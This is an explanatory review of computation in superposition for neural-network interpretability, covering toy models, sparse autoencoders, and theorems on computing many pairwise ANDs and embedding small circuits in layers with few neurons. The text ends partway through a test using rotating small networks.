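# Computation in superposition: what a finished theory could do for interpretability, and how far off it is

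## What superposition is and what a theory of it is expected to deliver

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant (the bias) to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. In most of the theoretical work that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. A layer of width d has d neurons, so it maps every input to a point in a d-dimensional space. Engineers design the training procedure but not the weights it produces, so they don't start out knowing what algorithm the weights carry out. Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to work out that algorithm.

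Interpretability would be much easier if every neuron responded to one recognisable property of the input. Researchers have found some that do, such as neurons in vision networks that respond to curves or to dog heads, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed looking for directions instead of neurons. In this account, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in activation space. If the features have values f₁ to fₘ and directions φ₁ to φₘ, the activation vector is the sum f₁φ₁ + … + fₘφₘ. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than the d dimensions of the space (m > d). Some feature directions must then overlap, because the space has room for only d directions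 at right angles to one another.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, can occur without superposition, so finding them is not enough to establish it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of two features whose perpendicular directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, and reversing the rotation separates the features perfectly. Random initialisation can also leave several features on one neuron, even in a network wide enough to give each feature its own. The survey therefore defines superposition as features having overlapping directions from which a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

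### Three features in two dimensions

Three features that are each 0 or 1 can be assigned three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of these directions is −½. The simplest way to read a feature is a linear readout, which here is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. A ReLU can follow the readout.

| Active features | Correct values | Linear readings | After a ReLU |
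|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the linear readout gives −½ for each of the two absent features. This error is called interference, and it occurs when the readout for one feature includes contributions from other active features whose directions overlap with its own. In this case the interference is all negative, so the ReLU removes it. With two features active, the readout gives half the correct value for each. With all three active, the directions cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as for an empty input, so no decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

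The scheme works as long as features rarely occur together. Suppose each is active independently with probability p. Of the inputs that contain any feature, about 10% contain more than one when p = 0.1, and about 1% do when p = 0.01. This is why nearly all of the theory assumes sparsity, the condition that the number s of features active on one input is much smaller than m.

Sparsity does little to improve a purely linear readout, because such a readout makes errors even when only one feature is active. Shi and colleagues work out a case with two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension. If each feature is active with probability p, a ReLU decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% at p = 0.01, while the best linear readout explains half, however sparse the features are. A researcher who tested for these features with a linear probe could easily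 conclude that the network had not stored them properly.

Features can overlap much less in wider layers than in two dimensions. Among m unit directions in d dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))) or more, a limit called the Welch bound. For three features in a plane the formula gives ½, as in the example. For a million features in a layer of width 1,000 it gives about 0.03. Interference adds up, so with s features active, each with a value of at most 1, the total error in a reading is at most s times the largest overlap. The number of directions that fit under a fixed overlap limit grows exponentially with d, so on this geometry alone a layer could hold an enormous number of sparse features.

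### The 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues built a small network to test whether training would produce such an arrangement. Each input x has m artificial features, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses x into a shorter list of d numbers, h = Wx. The network then reconstructs the input using the transpose of W, a bias b and a ReLU: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance assigned to each feature. The columns of W are the feature directions, so inspecting W after training shows how the network has arranged them.

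On dense inputs, a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions gives each of the five most important features its own dimension and drops the rest. A version without the ReLU does this at every level of sparsity. With the ReLU, the network fits in extra features as they become sparser, starting with the less important ones. These features first form opposite pairs, then other shapes. In an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average feature took up half a dimension over a wide range of sparsity, as it would in an opposite pair. Individual features also clustered at other fractions, which correspond to triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

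The reason is a tradeoff between the error from leaving a feature out and the error from interference when features share a dimension. A network with one dimension might have to represent two features, each independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If it stores one and ignores the other, it is wrong whenever the ignored feature is active, so its expected error is p. If it stores both in opposite directions, it is wrong only when both are active, but then it misses both, so its expected error is 2p². Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower expected error whenever p is below ½. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly sharp switch in their trained networks as they varied sparsity and importance.

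Later work has kept the model and changed its assumptions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) used 1,000 features of unequal frequency. The lengths of the learned directions clustered near 0 and 1, more frequent features were represented more often, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) changed the amount of superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gave all features equal importance and described an intermediate phase in which directions overlap but the network still leaves some features unrepresented. Superposition is robust, at least in toy models, but the tidy polygons may not be. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but were much less sure that the geometry would.

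### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Nobody knows a language model's features in advance, as an experimenter does with a toy model, so the usual way to look for them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network, on the language model's activations. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a matrix with many more rows than the vector has entries, adds a bias and applies a ReLU, which gives one number for each learned unit. Its decoder gives each unit a direction and adds up the directions in proportion to those numbers to approximate the original vector. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the unit activations, which pushes most units to zero on any one input. The learned directions form a sparse dictionary, and researchers hope that each matches one of the network's features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*,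 trained such autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The largest had about 34 million units, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on a given token (a word or piece of a word). The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Roughly 65% of the units in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the many later variants and their failures, such as dictionaries that change from one training run to the next.

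A transcoder is structured like a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to produce a layer's output from the layer's input, rather than to reproduce the input. It turns the input into a long list of mostly inactive units and computes the output from them, so it can stand in for the layer. Each unit reads from one direction and writes to another. The dot product of one unit's writing direction with a later unit's reading direction gives the strength of the direct connection between them, which is the same for every input. In principle, an analyst could list these connections to get a wiring diagram.

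Overlapping directions make the diagram misleading. In the example of the three features, the end-to-end weights WᵀW contain an entry of −½ between every pair. Someone reading those weights would report that each feature inhibits the other two, although the network only copies its input. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats such interference weights as a central obstacle to any account of a model that holds across inputs. Researchers now mostly avoid them by using attribution graphs, which trace the causes of a model's behaviour on one example. This was the main reason Olah and colleagues adopted attribution graphs.

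### Storing features and computing new ones

The 2022 toy model only reconstructs its input. A real layer also computes new features from old ones. For example, it might combine "the text is in French" and "the text is about law" into "the text is about French law". Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, pointed out that earlier models of superposition either involved almost no computation or left part of it outside superposition. Elhage and colleagues had also trained one small network that learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 sparse features with 40 neurons, where the obvious method needs two neurons per feature. They did not explain in general when this is possible or how far it can go.

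A good theory of storage does not supply that account, as the three-feature example shows. The standard way to compute the logical AND of two features that are 0 or 1 is a single neuron, ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), which outputs 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. With the linear readings from the table as inputs, the neuron computes ReLU(1 − ½ − 1) = 0 when only feature 1 is active, which is right. When features 1 and 2 are both active, it computes ReLU(½ + ½ − 1) = 0, which is wrong. In fact, it never fires on any input. The storage scheme achieves its low average error by doing badly on the rare inputs where two features occur together, and those are the only inputs an AND has to detect. A different bias and a larger output weight fix the neuron for pairs, but the analysis of storage does not provide them.

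A theory of computation in superposition also needs a stricter definition of a linearly represented feature. Researchers often require only that some flat boundary separate the activations where the feature is present from those where it is absent. Hänni and colleagues proved that this is too weak for computation. The gap between the two groups can be arbitrarily small, and some pairs of features are each separable but have an AND that remains inseparable after any further layer of neurons. They instead say a feature has an epsilon-linear representation if a linear readout returns its value, 0 or 1, with error below ε on every permitted input. Such features can be combined, because if two readings are each within ε of the truth, the output of the AND neuron described above is within 2ε of the correct value. This bound holds for every permitted input, whereas the toy model's training loss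 measures only average error.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) compares the number of neurons needed to represent m′ output features with the number needed to compute them. Representation can take as few as about log m′ neurons, but for a broad class of tasks, including lists of pairwise ANDs, computation takes at least about √(m′ log m′). Ignoring constants, a million features would need about 20 neurons to represent and about 4,500 to compute. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to carry out any task in the class once its weights are set. A single fixed task can take fewer neurons, as in Hänni and colleagues' construction for computing all pairwise ANDs at once. The gap is still exponential, so the number of features a layer could store is a poor guide to how many it could compute.

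### What the theory would have to deliver

Elhage and colleagues described the prize in terms of features. A method that could list every feature of a model would make it possible to assert that something is absent, for example that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in a given set of circuits. Such a list would still leave the algorithm out, because the algorithm lies in how a layer turns some features into others. Some researchers think that a settled theory of computation in superposition would close this gap, so that one could read the algorithm from the weights, and that interpretability might then advance abruptly. For this to happen, four conditions must all hold:

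1. Trained models compute this way. Large networks in actual use must make many new features with shared neurons. A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training finds them.
2. The theory correctly describes what the weights encode. Given the features that enter and leave a layer, it must separate the weights that carry out a step of the algorithm from those that are by-products of overlap.
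3. Someone can recover the encoding from a large model at feasible cost. A correct description could remain out of reach, because several sets of directions fit the same activations or because the search for the right set is too expensive.
4. The gain arrives abruptly. Interpretability would have to undergo a step change, a gain far larger than its recent rate of progress would give over the same time. A theory that improved existing tools a little each year would be valuable and would not meet this condition.

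These conditions can fail separately. A network could store its features in superposition but give each important computation its own neurons, and then the theory would be mathematically correct but wouldn't describe how the network does those computations. The theory could also be right about trained networks but need a decade of engineering before it was useful.

The claim is about a mature theory, so "mature" needs a definition. Without one, any disappointing result could be blamed on the theory being unfinished. A mature theory would begin with definitions that fit real features. Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a single definition of a feature and offered three working ones. Much of the theory of computation in superposition assumes that each feature is either present or absent and has one direction, but Shi and colleagues cite studies of language models from 2025 and 2026 in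 which some quantities vary along curved surfaces and some concepts occupy several dimensions. A mature theory would also need bounds that are informative at realistic sizes. Most results describe growth as the number of features, m, becomes very large, and ignore constants and powers of log m. For a dictionary of 34 million features, a neglected factor of (log₂ m)² is about 600, enough to erase the advantage of many constructions at the widths of real models.

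The theory would also need to explain which solutions training finds. Even in toy models, this depends on the objective. Shi and colleagues note that features gather into one large shared block under a quadratic objective, in cases where the ReLU version forms small polygons. The theory would also need a procedure for recovering the encoding from a network whose features are unknown, which is a different problem from reading features through a known encoder. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, the lowest being that some decoder can detect the feature. An adequate recovery procedure would have to reach the highest level, where an explanation in terms of features correctly predicts how the network's internal states and behaviour change under interventions it was not fitted to.

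## Proof that one layer can compute far more ANDs than it has neurons

Hänni and colleagues built their theory around a single task, which they call universal AND. The input is a list of m Boolean features, at most s of which are 1 at the same time. The layer has to compute the AND of every pair of features, which makes m(m − 1)/2 outputs, of which at most s(s − 1)/2 are 1 on any one input. Each output needs only an epsilon-linear representation in the layer's activations, not its own neuron. This means that for each pair, some linear readout gives the AND to within ε on every permitted input.

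The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This is exact, and every neuron has a plain meaning, so an analyst could read the algorithm from the weights. But 1,000 features need 499,500 neurons, and a million features need about 500 billion. Hänni and colleagues proved that when s is fixed, the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of log m. Their construction computes each AND with a small error, and its weights mean very little when read one neuron at a time.

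### Neurons that read random subsets

In the construction, each neuron connects to each feature independently with probability p. Connections have weight 1, all other weights are 0, and every neuron has a bias of −1. If n of a neuron's connected features are active, it outputs ReLU(n − 1), which is 0 when n is 0 or 1 and n − 1 otherwise. A positive output therefore means that at least two of the neuron's connected features are active, but it does not identify them.

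To read the AND of one pair of features, we average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both. A layer of d neurons has about dp² of these. The error in the average comes from other active features that happen to connect to the same neurons. In the table, s features are active in total, and n is the number of active features outside the pair that connect to a given neuron.

| Active members of the pair | Correct reading | Output of a neuron connected to both | Expected error |
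|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 + n | p(s − 2) |
| One | 0 | n | p(s − 1) |
| Neither | 0 | n − 1 if n is 2 or more, otherwise 0 | at most p²s(s − 1)/2 |

When at least one member of the pair is active, a single active outside feature is enough to cause an error. When neither is active, an error requires two active outside features on the same neuron, which is much rarer for small p. The errors are never negative, so a cut-off at ½ can produce false positives but not false negatives.

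A smaller p reduces the error, but it also leaves fewer neurons for each pair. With 2,000 neurons and p = 0.02, a pair shares 0.8 neurons on average, and about 45% of pairs share none, so the layer can't compute their ANDs. Hänni and colleagues set p = (log m)²/√d. Each pair then shares about (log m)⁴ neurons however wide the layer is, and any third feature connects to about (log m)⁶/√d of them, which is a smaller fraction in a wider layer. For fixed s, the paper bounds the error by a multiple of (log m)⁴/√d. Setting this bound equal to ε gives a width of about (log m)⁸/ε².

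### An example with 1,000 features and 2,000 neurons

The formula for p fails at small sizes. For m = 1,000 and d = 2,000 it gives 1.07 with natural logarithms, which is too large to be a probability. The construction still works if p is set to 0.1. Each neuron then reads about 100 features, and about 20 neurons read both features in any given pair. The obvious solution, with one neuron for each of the 499,500 pairs, would need about 250 times as many neurons.

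Suppose only features 1 and 2 are active. Every neuron they share outputs 1, so the reading for their AND is exactly 1. If features 1 and 3 are active instead, the AND of 1 and 2 should read 0. But about two of the 20 neurons shared by 1 and 2 also connect to feature 3, and those two output 1, so the reading is about 0.1. Each additional active feature adds about another 0.1.

That is the typical error, but the theorem is about the worst one. There are about 498.5 million ways to choose a pair and a third feature. The chance that the third feature connects to more than half of the neurons shared by the pair is about 1.7 in 100,000, so roughly 8,500 combinations have an error above 0.5. In each of them, a cut-off at 0.5 gives a false AND on an input with only two active features. Most of these large errors come from pairs that share unusually few neurons (about 34 pairs share five or fewer).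 If every pair shared exactly 20, only about 350 combinations would have an error above 0.5. An average two-feature input produces 0.03 false ANDs, so this layer would look good on a measure of average error.

Adding neurons quickly removes the exceptions. With p still at 0.1, the expected number of combinations above 0.5 falls to about 130 at 3,000 neurons, 2 at 4,000 and 0.03 at 5,000, so a random choice of weights at 5,000 neurons will almost certainly have no exceptions. The chance that any one combination is an exception falls exponentially with the number of neurons, while the number of combinations grows as m³, so the number of neurons has to grow only in proportion to log m. By the same calculation, a million features would need about 10,000 neurons, twice as many as a thousand features need.

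This explains why a logarithm appears, but not why the proof raises it to the eighth power. Hänni and colleagues wanted an argument that covers every input with a single set of weights. They choose p so that, as m grows, the probability of failure on any one input eventually falls below every inverse power of m. There are fewer than mˢ inputs with exactly s active features, so for fixed s the probability of failure on at least one of them is still tiny, and some choice of weights must succeed on all of them. The high powers of log m leave plenty of room for this step, which makes the result easy to prove but far too pessimistic as a guide to real sizes.

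### Three meanings of "linearly represented"

The theorem would be weaker, or trivial, if a linearly represented feature were defined differently. Hänni and colleagues compare the epsilon-linear definition with two others. The *weak* definition only requires a linear readout to be higher on every input that has the feature than on any input that lacks it. The *ReLU-linear* definition applies a ReLU to linear readings and requires the results to have a small average error over inputs. The error on one input is the Euclidean distance between the list of these results and the list of correct values.

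The ReLU-linear definition describes the 2022 toy model and suits a network that reconstructs its input, but it suits universal AND badly. When exactly two of 1,000 features are active, one of the 499,500 outputs should be 1 and the rest 0. If every output is wrong by 0.01, the outputs are still good enough for almost any later use, but their Euclidean distance from the correct answer is about 7. A layer that outputs only zeros has a distance of 1.

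Weak representation has a different fault. It sets no minimum on how much higher the readout must be. To prove that the AND of two such features can remain inseparable after any ReLU layer, the paper uses points (u, v) in a square around the origin, where one feature is u > 0 and the other is v > 0. According to the proof sketch, a layer's output can only change at a limited rate, but the AND switches between true and false across points that are arbitrarily close together.

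The sketch has a gap, because a weak representation doesn't need a jump. The function min(u, v) is positive exactly when both features are present, and three neurons can compute it as ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) − ReLU(u − v), so one layer can weakly represent the AND in the example. Changing the first feature to u ≥ 0 fixes the proof. The AND is then true at (0, 1) and false at (1, 0), so the readout must be higher at (0, 1). But the AND is false just to the left of (0, 1) and true just above (1, 0). Since every ReLU layer is continuous, the readout can't be higher at (0, 1) than at (1, 0).

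This rescue relies on a technicality about boundary points, so it doesn't show that weakly represented features generally cannot be combined. The argument about rates of change does prove that no ReLU layer can turn the two features of the original example into an epsilon-linear AND with ε below ½, because the reading would have to climb from near 0 to near 1 over an arbitrarily short distance. The AND may still be separable in principle, but with a margin so small that any noise destroys it. Epsilon-linear features are guaranteed a gap of at least 1 − 2ε, which a later layer can use.

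The size of ε also matters, because a linear readout of the original features already approximates every AND to within ¼ without any neurons. The readout (x₁ + x₂)/2 − ¼ equals −¼, ¼ or ¾ when zero, one or two of the features are active, while the AND equals 0, 0 or 1. No linear readout can do better. The values of any linear readout at (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same sum as its values at (0, 1) and (1, 0). For AND, those sums are 1 and 0, and four errors smaller than ¼ cannot add up to the difference of 1.

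A layer therefore needs an error below ¼ to beat a linear readout. The difference shows up when a later step adds ANDs together. The best linear approximations to (x₁ AND x₂) + (x₃ AND x₄) and to (x₁ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₄) are the same expression, so they lose the information about which features were paired. In the example with 1,000 features, 2,000 neurons beat the linear readout on a typical input with two active features, but not in the worst case. Keeping the error below ¼ for every pair and every single feature outside it, with p still at 0.1, takes about 22,000 neurons, which is still 23 times fewer than one neuron per pair.

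### Inputs that are already in superposition

So far, each input feature has had its own coordinate. A layer inside a network would more often receive features already packed into fewer dimensions, and Hänni and colleagues extend the result to that case. They give the m features almost perpendicular directions in a d-dimensional space. The layer must recover each feature by taking a dot product with its direction, then apply the random-subset weights. Both steps are linear, so a single weight matrix can do both.

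The recovery step adds interference. With random directions, each active feature disturbs the reading of every other feature by about 1/√d. A neuron in the construction reads pm features, and the interference from all these readings adds up, including those of inactive features. The theorem shows that a width of about √m/ε² is enough, again ignoring powers of log m. For a million features, √m is 1,000.

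The paper's abstract gives a width of m^(2/3) instead, or 10,000 for a million features, and the paper does not explain the difference. The exponent fits its treatment of deep networks, where a layer that reduces accumulated error works for up to about d^(1.5) features, so m features need a width of about m^(2/3). A layer of that width can therefore compute the ANDs a circuit needs with little enough error for further computation.

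A rough estimate of the noise in the single layer gives the same exponent. A neuron sums about pm disturbances of size 1/√d with random signs, for a total of about √(pm/d). With p close to 1/√d, this stays below 1 only if m is below d^(1.5). But this estimate assumes that every neuron must be correct. A readout that averages many neurons could still be accurate if some of them were wrong, so a width of √m remains possible. The main text says only that carefully tracking the error terms gives √m, and this is the hardest part of the published argument to follow.

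### Random layers

The weights in this construction were designed, but Hänni and colleagues also proved that a layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs readable. The weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero, and there are no biases. For plain inputs, a width of about 1/ε² is enough, up to powers of log m. Only the readout has to be designed. For features 1 and 2, it adds the activations of neurons whose weights from the two features have the same sign, subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result.

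The simplest cases show why this works, with activations measured in units of the weights' standard deviation. If only feature 1 is active, a neuron's activation depends on its weight from feature 1, not on the sign of its weight from feature 2. Both groups of neurons therefore have an average activation of 0.40, and the subtraction gives zero. If both features are active, weights of the same sign reinforce each other and weights of opposite signs partly cancel. The averages become 0.80 and 0.33, and the difference of 0.47 signals that both features are active. Other active features add noise to both groups, but this noise averages out as the layer gets wider.

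Random weights seem to be not much worse than weights chosen for the task. With 2,000 random neurons and exactly two active features, the typical error is about 0.1, much the same as in the designed layer. However, the random layer makes this error on all 499,500 readings, while the designed layer makes it mainly on the 1,996 pairs that contain exactly one of the active features.

The theorem also covers inputs in superposition if all the input vectors have about the same length, which roughly means that the same number of features is active each time. Without that condition, the proof needs two extra layers to even out the lengths. For inputs in superposition, m can be any fixed power of d, such as d³ or d¹⁰, and the error still shrinks as about 1/√d. So neither √m nor m^(2/3) is a real limit on the width of one layer in isolation.

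The random-layer result makes it more plausible that trained networks compute this way, since training would only have to find the readouts the network uses, not a special arrangement of weights. It also makes the computation harder to detect, because a researcher may be able to read an AND from a layer even if the network never uses it.

### Boolean features, few of them active

These theorems all concern features that are either present or absent. Hänni and colleagues think it plausible that continuous features, or features with more than two values, are common in real networks, and they leave the extension to future work. They also assume that later computation reads features linearly. They wrote that their framework "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

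The theorems show that suitable readouts exist but not how to find them. Shi and colleagues point out that choosing the readouts requires knowing the weights, and that the result gives no guarantee for a probe trained on finite data. For the designed layer, an analyst would also need to know the input features. Without them, a neuron's weights are just a list of about 100 randomly chosen connections, and the best available description is that the neuron counts how many of these are active. That description is accurate, but the analyst can't use it to determine which ANDs the next layer uses.

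The widths are asymptotic, and at realistic sizes the stated bound can exceed the obvious solution of one neuron per pair. For a million features, Shi and colleagues put the factor (log₂ m)⁸ alone at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. With ε = 0.1 the bound becomes 2.5 × 10¹² neurons, five times as many as the obvious solution. With natural logarithms it is about a quarter of the obvious solution, so the choice of base decides whether there is any saving, and the proof leaves a constant factor unspecified in any case. The construction itself may need far fewer neurons than the bound. The estimate of 10,000 neurons for a million features allows errors of up to ½ and only one outside feature, but it suggests that most of the factor of 2.5 × 10¹⁰ is slack in the proof, though finding sharper constants needs a different kind of analysis.

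Fixed sparsity is a more serious restriction because it affects the construction as well as the proof. In the example, one active member of a pair and five other active features produce an average error of 0.5. To hold the average error at 0.1 with ten active features, p must fall to about 0.011, and the layer needs about 162,000 neurons for each pair to keep 20 neurons. With 17 active features, the layer needs 512,000 neurons, more than the obvious solution uses.

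Features in a language model may well be less sparse than this. If the 34 million units in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary from 2024 were Boolean features, with about 300 active at once, the designed layer would need roughly 180 million neurons to compute all their pairwise ANDs with an average error of 0.1. A random layer would need about 70 million for a typical error of 0.1. Both widths are far smaller than the number of pairs, 580 trillion, but far larger than any layer in a real language model. But a real network doesn't need to compute every pair, and the width it needs depends on how many ANDs it uses and how many further steps of computation build on them.

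## From single layers to deep circuits and whole small networks

A layer inside a deep network computes with the previous layer's output, including its errors. Taking the AND of two readings can double their error, so an error of 0.01 can grow to 0.64 in six layers, enough to turn a 0 into a 1. That estimate assumes a separate neuron for each AND. A shared neuron also picks up the errors in its readings of unrelated features, so its error can grow faster.

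Doing the whole computation in one layer would avoid the problem. Hänni and colleagues show that this works for shallow Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates arranged in levels, here with at most two inputs per gate. An output after L levels depends on at most 2ᴸ of the original features and can be written as a weighted sum of ANDs of those features. A layer can compute ANDs of n features if its neurons have a bias of 1 − n, so that each fires only when at least n of its connected features are active. But the layer needs a separate block of neurons for every n from 2 to 2ᴸ, or 1,023 blocks for ten levels. Deep circuits therefore need many layers, with some way to remove errors between them.

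### How a correction layer works

Hänni and colleagues put an error-correction layer between successive layers of ANDs. It computes no new features. Its input is an epsilon-linear representation of the features, and its output represents the same features with less error. It works in three steps:

1. It takes a linear readout of each feature, which gives m noisy readings.
2. It writes the readings in a new code. Each feature has its own random set of about √(d/s) neurons, with a random sign for each neuron. The layer multiplies the feature's reading by these signs and adds the results to the neurons.
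3. It rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2.

One matrix carries out the first two steps, as in the single-layer construction, so the m readings never appear as separate numbers. Without noise, the total at each neuron would be a whole number, the sum of the signs of the active features that write to that neuron, which is why rounding helps. The rounding function is a staircase of ReLUs. One stair is 3·ReLU(x − ⅓) − 3·ReLU(x − ⅔), which is 0 until x reaches ⅓, climbs to 1 at ⅔ and stays there. Two stairs up and two down take eight ReLUs. The function rounds any total within ⅓ of the correct whole number to exactly that number.

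This can fail when three or more active features write to one neuron, because the total can exceed 2 and the rounding cuts it off. Such collisions are rare, because each feature writes to few neurons. Interference is the more serious limit. A neuron receives readings from about m/√(ds) features, nearly all of them inactive, and the errors in these readings add up with random signs. The total error must stay below ⅓.

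That requirement explains how many features the layer can handle. Even a freshly cleaned code has a reading error of about √(s/d), because the neuron sets of different features overlap. If the next correction layer receives errors of that size, the typical noise at each of its neurons is √(m/d) × (s/d)^(1/4). For a fixed s, this noise stays small as long as m is well below d^(1.5). *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also traces the d^(1.5) limit to the error that the correction layer can tolerate.

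In practice, the limit allows many more features than neurons only in very wide layers. With d = 10,000 and s = 4, d^(1.5) is a million, but with only 100,000 features the typical noise at a neuron is already 0.45, and almost half of the neurons are outside the tolerance of ⅓. With 10,000 features the noise is 0.14 and the rounding removes nearly all of it, but there is no superposition because there are only as many features as neurons. To represent ten times as many features as neurons with the noise still at 0.14, the layer would have to be about a million neurons wide, and the staircase would need eight ReLUs for each of those neurons. A design tuned for finite sizes could do better.

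### The deep-circuit theorem

The paper's main result about depth comes from alternating AND layers with correction layers. It applies to Boolean circuits with m gates at each of L levels, where L can be as large as any fixed power of m. The sparsity condition is that at most s values are 1 at any level, including the input. For any such circuit, some network of depth 2L and width about m^(2/3)s² (ignoring powers of log m) computes an epsilon-linear representation of every output on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that satisfy this condition. AND layers are enough for every kind of gate because the output of any two-input gate is a linear combination of its inputs and their AND. For example, x OR y equals x + y minus (x AND y).

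"Negligible" means that the fraction eventually falls below every inverse power of m. The single-layer theorem covered every input, but its proof needs a fixed s. Here s can grow with m, and the number of inputs then grows too fast to guarantee that the network works on all of them. The network will almost certainly work on an input chosen without seeing its random weights, but someone who knows the weights might be able to find an input on which it fails.

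Because of the factor s², the stated width saves neurons only if s is below m^(1/6). For a million features, m^(2/3)s² is 10,000 when s = 1 but a million when s = 10, enough to give each gate its own neuron. With 300 active features, about as many as are active at once in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024, a saving would require more than 700 trillion features in total. The theorem gives an upper bound, so narrower networks may well exist, but it doesn't show that a language model could gain anything from this construction.

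The proof is also incomplete, and Shi and colleagues describe it as a sketch with draft supporting material. In a real circuit some features feed many gates, which would cause too much interference, so the proof divides the gates into balanced groups. The sentence in the appendix claiming that this is always possible breaks off midway. A related section contains the drafting note "EXPAND" and gives a reading's target as 1 in a case where the AND is false and the symmetry argument gives 0. These gaps look repairable, and the calculation for the correction layer is easy to follow despite them. Shi and colleagues also warn against treating Hänni and colleagues' informal estimate, that a network can compute with about d² features, as a theorem.

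### Embedding many small networks in a large one

Logic gates are a narrow class of computation. A more general construction embeds many small networks, each doing something different, in one large network that has too few neurons to keep them apart. A first version appeared in 2024, but its analysis of multi-layer networks was wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, June 2025) found that the first construction's errors grow too much from layer to layer, and presented a corrected one. Since August 2025, the first version has carried a note that some of its mathematics was wrong, though not in a way that changed the main conclusions very much.

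Suppose we have T small networks, each with w neurons per layer, and at most z of them are active on any input. The large network has d neurons per layer, fewer than the Tw needed to store the small networks separately. *Circuits in Superposition 2* divides those d neurons into w blocks. The first neuron of every small network goes in the first block, the second neuron in the second block, and so on. Each small-network neuron gets S copies within its block, and any two small networks share at most one of the large network's neurons per block. We read a small-network neuron's activation by averaging its copies.

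This placement determines the large network's weights. For each small network, the large network reads the small network's activations, multiplies them by the small network's weights, and writes the results to the small network's copies in the next layer. These steps are linear, so they combine into one matrix per small network, and the large layer's weight matrix is the sum of all T matrices. The placement differs in every layer so that the same small networks do not keep interfering with one another.

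Noise enters in three ways:

- An active small network shares some neurons with inactive ones, so the readings of the inactive networks are not quite zero. The typical error is √(zw/d).
- The next layer multiplies these false readings by the weights of the inactive networks and writes the results to neurons that active networks also use. This is the largest source of error, and it first appears in the second layer.
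- Interference can switch a neuron on or off when it should not. The estimates for the other two sources are cautious enough to cover this error.

Without any suppression, the error would be multiplied by about √(Tw/d) at every layer. With ten small-network neurons for each neuron in the large network, that is a factor of about 3 per layer and 1,000 over six layers. The corrected construction prevents this by using the flat part of the ReLU, and it requires that a small amount of noise cannot switch on an inactive small network. A neuron that serves only inactive networks then stays at zero, so noise can travel only through the few neurons that active networks are using. The squared error in an active network now grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the typical error at layer l is about √((l − 1)zTw²/d²).

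### Why capacity depends on the number of weights

According to this formula, the average error is small if zTw² is much smaller than d². Here Tw² is the number of weights per layer in all the small networks together, and d² is the number in the large network. Making every active small network work on every input is harder than keeping the average error small. The post's rougher estimate for this worst case is a maximum of about d²/(z²w²) small networks, up to powers of logarithms. The distinction can matter because, as *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out, a layer with enough outputs can fail on most inputs even when the expected fraction of wrong outputs is below 10⁻²¹.

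Small networks can share neurons because most of the networks are inactive at any one time, with activations close to zero. However, an inactive network's weights remain in the matrix and multiply any false reading. Information theory also sets a limit, because specifying T unrelated networks requires specifying all their weights, and the large network can't store more information than its own weights can hold. The first version of the construction reached the same conclusion about total parameters, so that conclusion survived the correction.

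*Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up post, tests the construction on a network with hand-written weights, with d = 1,000, w = 4 and S = 6. The possible numbers of small networks at that size are very different:

| Basis of the count | Small networks |
|---|---|
| Separate neurons for each small network | 250 |
| The largest number that the post's placement method could fit | 557 |
| Upper limit for any placement with six copies and at most one shared neuron per block | 2,075 |
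| The scaling formula d²/(z²w²) with z = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms | 62,500 |

The formula describes how capacity grows with width, but it poorly predicts the actual capacity at this width. The 557 small networks have a combined 8,912 weights per layer, less than 1% of the million in each layer of the large network.

### A test with continuous values

Each small network in the test rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at each of five layers. Two of its four neurons carry the vector, and the other two carry an indicator that is 1 if the small network is active and 0 if not. The indicator was necessary because the construction requires inactive networks to suppress small errors, and a rotation alone leaves the size of an error unchanged. The small networks also had similar weights, contrary to one of the original assumptions, so the large network had to handle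 their average weights separately.

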